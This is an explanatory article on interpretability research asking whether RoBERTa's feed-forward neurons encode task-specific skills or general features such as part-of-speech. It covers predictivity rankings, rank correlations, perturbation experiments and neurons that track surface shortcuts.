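# Whether neurons in language models are task-specific or encode general features such as part-of-speech

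## Neurons, tasks and the two answers to be tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Training on a large body of text sets the network's weights, and with some further adjustment the model can handle particular tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a news article is about business or sport. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each containing thousands of small computing units called neurons. A few neurons correspond to things a person would recognise. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists early cases from older network designs, including neurons that respond to brackets, sentiment and length.

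A neuron's output may predict the answer to a task for at least two reasons. The neuron may encode a skill specific to that kind of task, or it may encode a general property of the text, such as each word's part of speech, that helps with most tasks, including this one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) posed this question about RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in masked words, in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. The answer affects whether an engineer can change one behaviour of a model by editing a few neurons without disrupting its other behaviours.

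### The neuron in a feed-forward layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In the base-sized RoBERTa the list has 768 entries. Each layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each position separately. In the notation of Wang and colleagues it computes

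FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

where x is the token's vector, K and V are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and f is a non-linear function that acts on each number by itself. ReLU, a common choice of f, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

Each neuron corresponds to one row of K and one row of V. The layer multiplies the token's vector, entry by entry, with the neuron's row of K, adds up the products, adds the neuron's offset and applies f to get the neuron's activation for that token. The layer then multiplies the neuron's row of V by this activation. Its output is the sum of these scaled rows over all neurons, plus b₂. For example, if f is ReLU, x is (3, 1), the row of K is (1, −2) and the offset is 0.5, the activation is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the row of V is (0.2, 0.4), the neuron adds (0.3, 0.6) to the output. If x is (1, 3) instead, the sum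 is −4.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

Because the weights stay fixed after training while the activation changes with every token, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the neuron as the pair of weight vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated the rows of K as pattern detectors and tested the idea on 160 neurons from a 16-layer model. For each neuron, an expert read the 25 training fragments that activated it most. The experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as fragments that end in the word "substitutes" or fragments about television shows.

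The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the token's vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). RoBERTa-base follows that convention, so it has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in all.

### The other thing called a neuron

Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron. By this definition, the output of a BERT-base layer (BERT-base is a close relative of RoBERTa) has 768 neurons and that of an attention head has 64. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) also studied individual dimensions of the vectors inside trained models and called them neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based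 Language Models*, use "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through an element-wise non-linear function and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". This narrower usage avoids confusion, because a result about dimensions does not automatically hold for feed-forward neurons.

One reason is that many neurons contribute to each dimension. Each neuron can add to all 768 dimensions, and each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which also contains the output of the attention blocks. If a dimension marks adjectives, hundreds of neurons may be responsible, and zeroing the dimension interferes with all of them.

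There is also a mathematical reason. If the space of token vectors is rotated, so that every dimension becomes a blend of the old ones, and the reverse rotation is built into the neighbouring weights, the model's output stays the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) restates this result and notes exceptions, such as the separate gain that normalisation applies to each dimension. This does not work for feed-forward neurons, because f acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If (3, −1) is first rotated a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on the neurons' own axes. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful.

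In practice, training can favour some axes even where the mathematics does not. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each dimension of one model with the best-correlated dimension of another and checked the match on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original dimensions and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original dimensions scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. Targets such as grammatical well-formedness gave the same pattern on average. But the best rotation they could find did far better than the original dimensions. This suggests that single dimensions carry some meaning, but much of the relevant structure lies in combinations of them.

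### A skill or a part-of-speech

Part-of-speech is the grammatical class of a word in its sentence, such as noun, verb, adjective or preposition. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", an example from Sajjad and colleagues, "receives" is a verb, "in" a preposition and "capital" a noun. The class depends on how the word is used ("record" can be a noun or a verb), so a model needs context to identify it correctly.

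A RoBERTa neuron shown by Wang and colleagues illustrates the task-specific answer. Its activation tends to be much higher for favourable film reviews than for unfavourable ones. Such a neuron should also help with other sentiment tasks, such as judging whether a tweet is positive, but should be almost useless for telling business news from sport. "Task-specific" therefore has to mean specific to a type of task, here judging sentiment, rather than to film reviews alone.

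If the general-feature answer is right, a neuron might activate strongly on adjectives and be useful for several tasks. Reviewers express much of their opinion through adjectives, so later layers could use this neuron to find the words that reveal sentiment. It would also help with inference, since a red car is a car but a car need not be red, and with topic classification, since "fiscal" suggests business.

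The adjective neuron's activation does not distinguish "superb" from "dreadful", so it would predict the label badly unless favourable reviews contained more or fewer adjectives than unfavourable ones. A general feature could therefore be important to a task and still rank low in a list of neurons ordered by how well each one predicts the answer. This seems to be the main weakness of any test that relies only on such lists.

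### Comparing two rankings

Give every neuron a score for every task, sort the neurons by score, and each task yields a ranking. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and around 0 for unrelated ones. The formula assumes no ties; when there are ties, one computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks instead. The following example uses invented ranks for five neurons on three tasks.

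| Neuron | Film reviews | Tweets | d², reviews and tweets | News topics | d², reviews and topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 30 |

For film reviews and tweets, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. For film reviews and news topics, ρ = 1 − (6 × 30)/(5 × 24) = −0.5.

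With five neurons these values mean little, because 8 of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more by chance. If the neurons in a layer of 3,072 were independent, chance would rarely move ρ more than 0.04 from zero. A correlation of 0.2 between two tasks would then be real but weak.

Rank correlation covers the whole list, including the thousands of neurons that matter to neither task, so it can be near zero even when two tasks share their most important neurons. If the top 31 neurons in a 3,072-neuron layer were identical for both tasks and the rest were in unrelated orders, ρ would be about 0.03.

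Overlap avoids this problem by comparing only the top-ranked neurons. It is the number of neurons that are among the best k for both tasks, divided either by k or by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. The choice matters, since two sets of 100 with 50 neurons in common overlap by 50% under the first formula and 33% under the second.

Either figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of k neurons out of N share k²/N neurons on average, which is k/N of each set. The top 1% of RoBERTa-base is 369 neurons, and two random sets of that size would share fewer than four on average. An overlap of 10% would be ten times chance but would leave 90% of each set unshared, so an author could use it to support either answer, depending on which fact they stress. Chance overlap would also be higher if the selection method drew both sets from the same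 three layers for reasons unrelated to the tasks, because random choice within those layers would give an overlap of 4%.

### Perturbation and ablation

A high rank shows that a neuron's activation correlates with the answer, but not that the model depends on the neuron. To test for dependence, experimenters change the activation. Perturbation adds random noise to the activations of chosen neurons. Wang and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Ablation replaces the activations, commonly with zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on another input.

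In both cases the experimenter runs the altered model on a task and records the drop in accuracy. Noise in any few hundred neurons may do some harm, so the drop needs a comparison. Sajjad and colleagues describe the usual one, which is to disturb the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Suppose a model scores 90% on film reviews, 88% with 300 random neurons disturbed, and 72% with the 300 best neurons for tweets disturbed. The choice of neurons then accounts for 16 points of the drop, so the tweet neurons evidently matter for film reviews.

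Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can push a model into states that never arise on normal text, so the damage may reflect the unusual state more than the role of the neurons. They also note that later components can compensate for what is missing ("self-repair"), so a small drop does not prove that the neurons had no role. In addition, guessing scores 50% on a two-way task with balanced labels, so a model that starts at 60% can lose only ten points before it reaches chance. Raw drops on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

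### What each answer predicts

If the neurons that matter for tasks mostly carry general features, a neuron that ranks high for one task should rank high for the others, whatever their type. Rank correlations should be high between all tasks, and the sets of top-ranked neurons should overlap well above chance. Disturbing the top neurons for film reviews should also hurt performance on inference and news topics more than disturbing random neurons does.

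If the neurons carry task-specific skills, film reviews and tweets should still produce similar rankings, and disturbing the neurons of one should also harm the other. But the rankings for film reviews and news topics should be close to unrelated, and disturbing the neurons of one should harm the other about as much as disturbing random neurons.

Under both answers, neuron rankings should agree for tasks of the same type, such as classifying film reviews and classifying tweets, so these pairs alone can't show which answer is right. A test also needs pairs of different types, to measure how much less their rankings agree. This comparison is still confounded, because tasks of the same type often use similar texts. Two sets of film reviews share vocabulary and style as well as the task of judging sentiment, and any of these could produce similar rankings.

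If disturbing a set of neurons hurt every task, that would show the neurons are general, but not that they encode part-of-speech. Sajjad and colleagues report that in translation models, the dimensions with the most effect on performance mainly encoded word position, along with closed classes such as conjunctions and punctuation. The models were less sensitive to the dimensions that ranked highest for the linguistic properties the researchers had probed for. Testing a claim about part-of-speech therefore requires disturbing neurons selected for part-of-speech.

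Both answers could also be right, but in different layers. Lower layers might hold general features and upper layers task-specific skills, in which case the rank correlation between film reviews and news topics should fall from the bottom of the model to the top. An average over layers would hide this, because a correlation that falls steadily from 0.6 in the lowest layer to 0 in the highest averages 0.3, which looks like mild generality everywhere. Geva and colleagues give some reason to expect such a fall, since shallow patterns such as a shared last word dominated layers 1 to 9 of their model and patterns of meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16. But shallow neurons aren't necessarily general, since one that responds to the word "substitutes" would help with very few tasks. A single neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in which case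 it could rank high for two tasks without any one feature being common to both.

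## Ranking neurons by task in RoBERTa and comparing the rankings

To find out whether RoBERTa's neurons are task-specific or encode general features, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of RoBERTa-base for each of seven tasks and compared the rankings. The model has about 110 million parameters and is very small and old by 2026 standards. Other researchers have since applied the method to different models, with similar results so far.

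### Soft prompts

RoBERTa only fills in blanks, so Wang and colleagues framed each task that way. The input is a mask token, which stands for a missing word, followed by 127 soft prompt tokens and then the text to classify. Each soft prompt token is a vector of 768 numbers used in place of a word's vector. Training adjusts these numbers, 97,536 per task, until the model tends to fill the blank with the right label word, "Positive" or "Negative". This procedure, called prompt tuning, leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

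Comparing the rankings across tasks depends on those frozen weights. A neuron in layer 9 has the same weights when the model classifies film reviews as when it classifies news, so its ranks on the two tasks describe the same neuron.

The soft prompt also provides a fixed place to read activations. A neuron has one activation per token, and reviews vary in length, so getting one number per review normally requires a rule for combining activations. Wang and colleagues read activations only at the 127 prompt positions, because these are present for every input and the attention blocks can carry information to them from the text. When they instead used the average or maximum over the text's tokens, as earlier studies had done, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons. They don't know why, and leave the question to later work.

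### The predictivity score

For each neuron and each prompt token, the method averages the neuron's activation over the training set to get a baseline. It then uses the neuron as a crude classifier on separate validation examples. An activation above the baseline counts as a prediction of label 1 (such as favourable), and any other activation counts as a prediction of label 0. The accuracy, Acc, is the share of predictions that are correct.

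A neuron that guesses wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that guesses right 90% of the time, since reversing the guesses is trivial. The score at one token is therefore max(Acc, 1 − Acc), which can't fall below 50%. The neuron's score for the whole prompt is its score at the best of the 127 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained five prompts per task from different random starts, and a neuron's predictivity is its average over the five:

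Pred(N) = (1/5) Σᵢ maxⱼ max(Acc(N, pᵢⱼ), 1 − Acc(N, pᵢⱼ))

Here N is the neuron and pᵢⱼ is token j of prompt i. The neurons with the highest predictivity are the task's skill neurons.

The following example is invented. Suppose a neuron's activations at one prompt token are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0 on four training reviews, so that the baseline is 0.4. On six validation reviews it does this:

| Invented review | Label | Activation | Guess | Correct? |
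|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | favourable | 0.8 | favourable | yes |
| I loved every minute. | favourable | 0.5 | favourable | yes |
| Better than I had feared. | favourable | 0.2 | unfavourable | no |
| Dull from start to finish. | unfavourable | 0.1 | unfavourable | yes |
| The plot makes no sense. | unfavourable | 0.0 | unfavourable | yes |
| A waste of a good cast. | unfavourable | 0.6 | favourable | no |

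Four of six guesses are right, so the score at this token is 67%. Suppose the same neuron gets only one of the six right at another token. Its accuracy there is 17%, and reversing the guesses gives 83%. If no other token gives a higher score, the neuron scores 83% for this prompt. If the other four prompts give 100%, 83%, 67% and 67%, its predictivity is the average, 80%.

Wang and colleagues split each task with three labels into two yes-or-no questions, such as positive against negative and neutral against not neutral. They ranked the neurons on both questions and took equal numbers from the two lists, so the top 100 neurons for such a task are the top 50 from each.

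### Seven tasks and their best neurons

The seven tasks fall into three types. The table compares the accuracy of the whole model after prompt tuning with that of the best single neuron. For the three-label tasks, Tweet and MNLI, the last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier (logistic regression) whose only inputs are the activations of two neurons, the best one for each yes-or-no question.

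| Task | Type | What the model must decide | Prompt tuning (%) | Best neuron (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | is a film review favourable? | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | sentiment | is a review from the Internet Movie Database favourable? | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | sentiment | is a tweet positive, negative or neutral? | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | inference | does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 76.8 | 74.7 |
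| QNLI | inference | does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News | topic | is an article about business or sport? | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | topic | is an article about a company or an athlete? | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The neurons are comparable to prompt tuning on six of the seven tasks, though Wang and colleagues describe them as comparable on all seven. On Tweet, the two best neurons fall 14 points short of prompt tuning, and their accuracy varied more between trials than on any other task. The model therefore seems to use more than one or two neurons for Tweet.

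For the other tasks, a neuron could match the model's accuracy because it registers an answer that other parts of the model have already worked out, without helping to produce that answer. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the ranking and found that highly predictive neurons tend to sit in the upper layers, which fits this explanation. But the best neuron on SST-2 still reaches 78.1% when the prompt consists of random vectors not tuned for the task. Nothing in such a prompt calls for an answer about sentiment, so the neuron can't merely be copying one.

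### Agreement within a type and between types

Wang and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the neuron rankings for each pair of tasks in each layer, then averaged it over the 12 layers. The seven tasks form 21 pairs, five of which are of the same type (three sentiment pairs, one inference pair and one topic pair). They found "obviously higher" correlations for pairs of the same type and concluded that skill neurons are task-specific. They also report that correlations differ by layer, with rankings more task-specific in higher layers.

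The task-specific answer predicts this pattern, but some of the same-type pairs are nearly the same task. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews. Wang and colleagues kept only two of AG News's four topics, business and sport, and two of DBpedia's fourteen, companies and athletes. They reasoned that different topics need different skills, so only matching topics could show a shared skill. That is sensible, but the pair then tests whether the same distinction produces the same ranking in two collections of articles. A neuron that responds to sports vocabulary would do well on both. Pairs such as Tweet with SST-2, or MNLI with QNLI, are more informative because either the texts or the questions differ.

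Ackermann and Ohmer used RoBERTa-base and T5-base with eight tasks in four types. They trained five prompts of 100 tokens for each task and again found high correlations within types but not between them. Two of the tasks are to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One uses questions from the website Quora and the other uses sentences from news articles, so style and subject matter are less likely to explain the agreement. Two other tasks involve ethical judgement, but RoBERTa scored only 65% and 70% on them, which makes the neurons that best predict their labels harder to interpret.

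Correlations were consistently higher in T5 than in RoBERTa, and Ackermann and Ohmer suspect that this is because many of T5's neurons are inactive on any given input. Neurons that are inactive on every task rank at the bottom for every task, which raises the correlations even if the tasks rank the active neurons differently. The gap between same-type pairs and other pairs remained after the researchers rescaled the correlations to allow for this. The evidence is therefore the comparison between pairs, since the size of a single correlation means little.

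Evidence other than rank correlations also suggests that the types are real. A soft prompt tuned for one task often works on another of the same type, as Ackermann and Ohmer confirmed. An earlier study had found that such transfer works better when the two prompts activate the same neurons. When Wang and colleagues recomputed this measure of shared activation using only the target task's top 20% of neurons by predictivity, its average correlation with successful transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The ranking therefore picks out neurons related to whether two tasks require the same thing.

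Whole rankings can agree overall even when their top few neurons differ. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict whether Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 348,160 feed-forward neurons, will answer a question wrongly. They used a different selection method, training a classifier separately on three sets of questions with a penalty that forces nearly all of its weights to zero. This selected 10 neurons for general trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for questions people had typed into a search engine. Trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, trivia and search questions shared one, and biomedicine and search questions shared none.

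Two sets that small would almost never share even one neuron by chance. But most of the selected neurons still differ across three versions of the same judgement, and the likely reason is redundancy. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some unselected neuron, and a penalty of this kind selects more or less arbitrarily among near-duplicates. A predictivity ranking is less affected because it scores each neuron separately, so near-duplicates all get similar scores. Even so, a top-ranked neuron may be one of many that would serve equally well, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the only place where a skill resides.

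### Why the score can miss a general feature

None of the seven tasks requires identifying a part of speech. Wang and colleagues could have ranked the neurons by, for example, how well each one distinguishes sentences with a marked noun from those with a marked verb, then correlated that ranking with the one for film reviews. Without such a ranking, the study tests only indirectly whether neurons encode general features.

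The scoring formula also shows how low a general feature, such as the adjective neuron described earlier, would score. Suppose that the two labels are equally common. Let p₁ be the share of label-1 examples on which a neuron's activation exceeds its baseline at some prompt token, and p₀ the same share for label-0 examples. The neuron is right on p₁ of the former and on 1 − p₀ of the latter, so its accuracy is (p₁ + 1 − p₀)/2, and its score at that token is

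½ + |p₁ − p₀|/2

A neuron's score depends only on the difference in how often it exceeds its baseline on each label. If the adjective neuron exceeds its baseline on 60% of both favourable and unfavourable reviews, it scores 50%, the same as a neuron that does nothing. If it exceeded its baseline on only 50% of unfavourable reviews, it would score 55%, far below the 91.6% of the best neuron for SST-2.

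Reading activations only at the prompt positions adds to the difficulty. A neuron that marks nouns would presumably activate where the nouns are, and the soft prompt contains none. Attention could carry a summary to the prompt positions, such as how many nouns the text contains, but information about each word's part of speech would mostly stay at that word's position. A part-of-speech neuron could therefore be active throughout every review but show almost no activity at the positions used for the ranking.

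Despite these limits, the rankings are good evidence that the neurons that *best predict the label* differ from one type of task to another, and therefore that those neurons don't mainly carry all-purpose features. But RoBERTa may also have general neurons that all seven tasks depend on, and the rankings are poor evidence about that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also picks up neurons with general skills, and they leave the careful study of those to future work.

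Rankings of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, came out quite differently from the RoBERTa neuron rankings. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) ranked the heads of a 66-billion-parameter model by their importance to each of a range of tasks. The rankings for every pair of tasks had a statistically significant positive correlation, though the correlations were weaker for a task that involved reading long passages and applying common sense. The contrast with RoBERTa could come from the component (heads rather than neurons), the score (importance to a task rather than prediction of its labels) or the model. Still, the result shows that one component can matter to many tasks, which a score based on predicting labels would probably miss.

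### The shared label words

All seven tasks used the same label words. RoBERTa had to fill the blank with "Positive" or "Negative" (or "Neutral", where there was a third label) even when the question was whether an article was about a company or an athlete. A neuron that only helps the model produce the word "Positive" could therefore look like a skill neuron for all seven tasks.

Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with five random choices of label words from RoBERTa's vocabulary for each task and comparing the resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.87, so the order of the neurons depends mostly on the task and only slightly on the label words. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from training the prompts from different random starts, which would change the rankings slightly even with the same label words.

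The shared words are unlikely to explain the main result, which is the gap in correlation between same-type pairs of tasks and the rest. All 21 pairs have these words in common, so any agreement the words create should appear between film reviews and news topics as well as between film reviews and tweets. That would raise all the correlations and make the neurons look more general than they are, but it would not by itself produce the gap.

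### Maxima, untrained models and untuned prompts

A neuron's score is the higher of two accuracies at the best of 127 tokens, and the top neurons are picked from 36,864. Taking the maximum over so many candidates will produce a high score even if none of them carries any information. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues ran the procedure on models with random weights. They also ran it on RoBERTa with untuned prompts, which were either random vectors or instructions written by a person. The table gives the accuracy of the best neurons in each case.

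| Task | Guessing (%) | Untrained model (%) | RoBERTa, random prompt (%) | RoBERTa, written prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 |

The best neurons of untrained models reach between 52.8% and 62.7% accuracy on the two-label tasks. A rough calculation shows how much of that is luck. SST-2 has 13,470 validation examples, so an uninformative neuron's accuracy at one token would typically be within half a point of 50%. If all of the roughly 4.7 million combinations of neuron and token were independent, the best would reach about 52%. Averaging over five prompts would lower this somewhat. Luck can therefore explain most of the difference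 between 50% and the 52.8% on SST-2, but not the 62.7% on AG News, which has nearly as many validation examples.

The activations of neurons in an untrained model must reflect real differences between AG News articles. Random weights still turn different inputs into different activations, and articles about sport differ from articles about business in their words and perhaps in their length. A neuron with random weights could respond to such a difference without representing a topic in any useful sense. The untrained neurons' accuracy is therefore a better baseline than 50% for judging the trained model. After prompt tuning, the trained model's best neurons far exceed that baseline on every task except Tweet.

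Wang and colleagues also conclude from the last two columns that RoBERTa must have acquired its highly predictive neurons in its original training on text, since they exist before any tuning, and that the soft prompt mainly makes them easier to find. The topic tasks strongly support this, because even an untuned prompt reveals neurons with at least 96% accuracy. The Tweet results don't support it, because RoBERTa with an untuned prompt does no better there than an untrained model. The untrained model's score didn't vary between trials, as would happen if the small classifier always gave the most common label. On MNLI, RoBERTa with an untuned prompt beats the untrained model by only a few points. On hard tasks, therefore, a neuron's ability to predict the label seems to depend a good deal on the tuned prompt, and it is less clear that the neuron encoded the skill before tuning.

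Wang and colleagues scored each neuron at its best prompt token. When they averaged over the prompt tokens instead, or did not count reversed guesses, the scores on SST-2 fell considerably. A skill neuron typically predicts the label at only some of the 127 prompt positions, so whether a neuron is predictive depends on the prompt and the position.

### Words related to the top neurons

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a skill neuron just responds to certain keywords. For each task's top neuron, they ranked words in two ways, by how similar each word's vector was to the neuron's weights and by the average activation each word produced. They read the ten words at either end of each list and concluded that the words were unrelated to sentiment or the other tasks.

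Many of the lists do look like noise. The words whose vectors best match the top SST-2 neuron are mostly fragments in capital letters, such as "AGES" and "ITIES". But the opposite end of that list includes "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a critic might use to describe a bad film, and the words with the lowest average activation include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". These words do seem to convey sentiment. More surprisingly, so do some words in the lists for a top MNLI neuron, even though MNLI is about whether one sentence follows from another. "Success" and "Congratulations" appear at one end of its list of matching words, and "ruin", "screwed" and "spite" are among the words with the lowest activations.

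This neuron may relate to good and bad in general, and the model may use it for inference because the label word for contradiction was "Negative". The high correlation between rankings with random label words counts against this, although it describes the whole ranking and not the top neuron. The check is weak evidence either way, because lists of ten words are easy to over-interpret, and without the same lists for a few randomly chosen neurons we can't know how often such patterns arise by chance.

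The test Wang and colleagues ran provides even less evidence about part-of-speech. They looked for words that would give away the answer to a task, and a neuron that preferred nouns or adverbs of every kind would have passed. Detecting such a preference would require sorting the neuron's preferred words by grammatical class and comparing the counts with those for other neurons.

### Surface cues that predict the label

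Data sets often contain shallow regularities that happen to correlate with the label, and a skill neuron might encode one of these instead of a skill or a broad linguistic feature. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that it can find such neurons, and applies it to the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, a family of text-generating models.

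They dropped the requirement that a neuron predict the task's label. They trained 20 soft prompt tokens and placed them after the instruction, because each position in Qwen receives information only from earlier positions. They then chose a number that can be computed for every example, such as whether the example has a certain property or how badly the model did on it, and correlated each neuron's activation with that number. If the number is the label of a two-label task, the procedure is nearly the same as the original. Qwen's neurons also differ slightly from RoBERTa's, because each one's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a non-linear function.

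One experiment used HANS, a collection of inference examples designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. A well-known shortcut is lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence follows from another if it is made of the same words. This often works, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". Zhao and colleagues searched for neurons whose activation correlates with whether an example belongs to the lexical-overlap group. The ten best had absolute correlations of at least 0.43, while most neurons were much closer to zero. The best neuron's activations also differed between the two other groups in HANS, which test other shortcuts, although it was not selected for separating them.

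In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice arithmetic questions and searched for neurons whose activation tracks the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the right answer. They did not specify in advance what feature the neurons should encode. When they read the ten questions that produced the lowest activations in the selected neuron, they noticed that all were multiplications in which the last digit alone identifies the right answer. For instance, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, because 0 × 3 = 0, and one of the options, 2959598230, did. They then plotted the neuron's activations separately for questions with and without this shortcut, and the two groups were clearly distinct.

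Suppose a model has a neuron that detects lexical overlap, and someone ranks the model's neurons on an ordinary inference task. If overlap is high in 70% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and in 30% of the pairs where it doesn't (invented figures), the neuron will score 70% by the formula above. It will look like a skill neuron for inference although it only detects shared words. It would probably also do well on QNLI, since a sentence that answers a question tends to repeat some of the question's words. The rankings for MNLI and QNLI would then agree, as the task-specific answer predicts, but the agreement would come from word overlap rather than a shared skill.

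A neuron that detects lexical overlap is neither clearly task-specific nor clearly general. Lexical overlap is a general property of a pair of texts and could help with paraphrase detection as well as inference, but it is useless for judging a single review. Under the rank correlations, the neuron would count as task-specific.

One way to tell whether neurons encode a skill or cues in the text is to keep the task and alter the text. Ackermann and Ohmer did this with adversarial versions of three tasks, in which small changes such as typing errors, synonyms or added distractions tend to fool models without changing the right answer. Neurons that encode the ability to judge sentiment should rank near the top for both the original SST-2 reviews and the altered ones. But the correlation between RoBERTa's ordinary and adversarial rankings was only between −0.01 and 0.07 on the three tasks. In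 T5 it was between 0.57 and 0.84, and the contrast between the two models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer allowed for T5's generally higher correlations.

For RoBERTa, this result seems to count against the idea of a robust skill, but the test is harsher than it seems. It uses adversarial examples designed to defeat models based on RoBERTa and its relative BERT, and RoBERTa's accuracy on them was below 50% in all three cases. The changes to the text may have worked by disrupting the neurons RoBERTa normally uses for the task. Ackermann and Ohmer favour roughly this explanation, and suggest that T5 does a little better because it keeps using some of the same neurons. However, a neuron that follows a surface cue would produce the same result, because the attack alters the surface of the text.

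Ackermann and Ohmer also found that almost every neuron predicted the labels of the adversarial data better than the model did. This is partly guaranteed when the model's accuracy is below 50%, because they scored each neuron on its guesses or their reverse, whichever was more accurate. But the best neurons also beat the model when only unreversed guesses were counted. RoBERTa evidently contains information about the right answer that it doesn't use. Qwen may not use its shortcut neurons either. Zhao and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave it to future work to test whether changing these neurons changes the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues did run such a test on RoBERTa, and found that adding noise to a task's skill neurons reduced accuracy more than adding it to random neurons.

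## Disturbing one task's neurons and testing another task in RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the top neurons are task-specific. They added noise to one task's top neurons and measured how well the model then performed the same task or a different one.

### Measuring the damage

Wang and colleagues disturbed neurons in groups, in order of predictivity. The most direct approach would be to disturb each neuron separately and record the loss, but they rejected this because testing each of the 36,864 neurons on every task would take too much computation.

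Wang and colleagues ranked neurons using one task, the source task, and measured accuracy on an evaluation task, which could be the same task or a different one. They added random noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, to the activations of the top-ranked neurons, then extended it to neurons further down the ranking. Measuring the prompt-tuned model's accuracy at each step gives a curve of accuracy against the share of neurons disturbed. Disturbing neurons in random order gives a second curve, and the area between the two is the "neuronal importance" of the source task to the evaluation task.

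The following example uses invented figures. The evaluation task is to judge the sentiment of tweets, and the source tasks are film reviews and news topics.

| Neurons disturbed | Accuracy, random order (%) | Accuracy, film-review order (%) | Gap | Accuracy, news-topic order (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 10% | 69 | 60 | 9 | 67 | 2 |
| 20% | 67 | 52 | 15 | 63 | 4 |
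| 30% | 64 | 46 | 18 | 58 | 6 |

The area between two neighbouring rows is the average of their gaps times the ten percentage points that separate them. These areas add up to 4.5 × 10 + 12 × 10 + 16.5 × 10 = 330 for film reviews and 1 × 10 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 90 for news topics. Dividing by the width of 30 gives average extra losses of 11 points and 3 points. In this example, the film-review neurons matter much more for tweets than the news-topic neurons do, but the news-topic neurons still matter more than random ones.

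### Damage within and between types of task

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on all seven tasks fell much faster when they disturbed the task's own top neurons than when they disturbed random ones. Ackermann and Ohmer found the same in RoBERTa-base and T5-base when they set the top 1% to 15% of neurons to zero. The models therefore depend on these neurons, at least as a group. If the neurons only reflected an answer computed elsewhere, without affecting the output, disturbing them would not lower accuracy like this.

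Tweet is the main example for the question of specificity. Its accuracy fell much more when the noise followed the SST-2 or IMDB order than when it followed the order of an inference or topic task. Tweets differ from film reviews in style and subject, so the neurons the tasks share more plausibly relate to sentiment than to film vocabulary.

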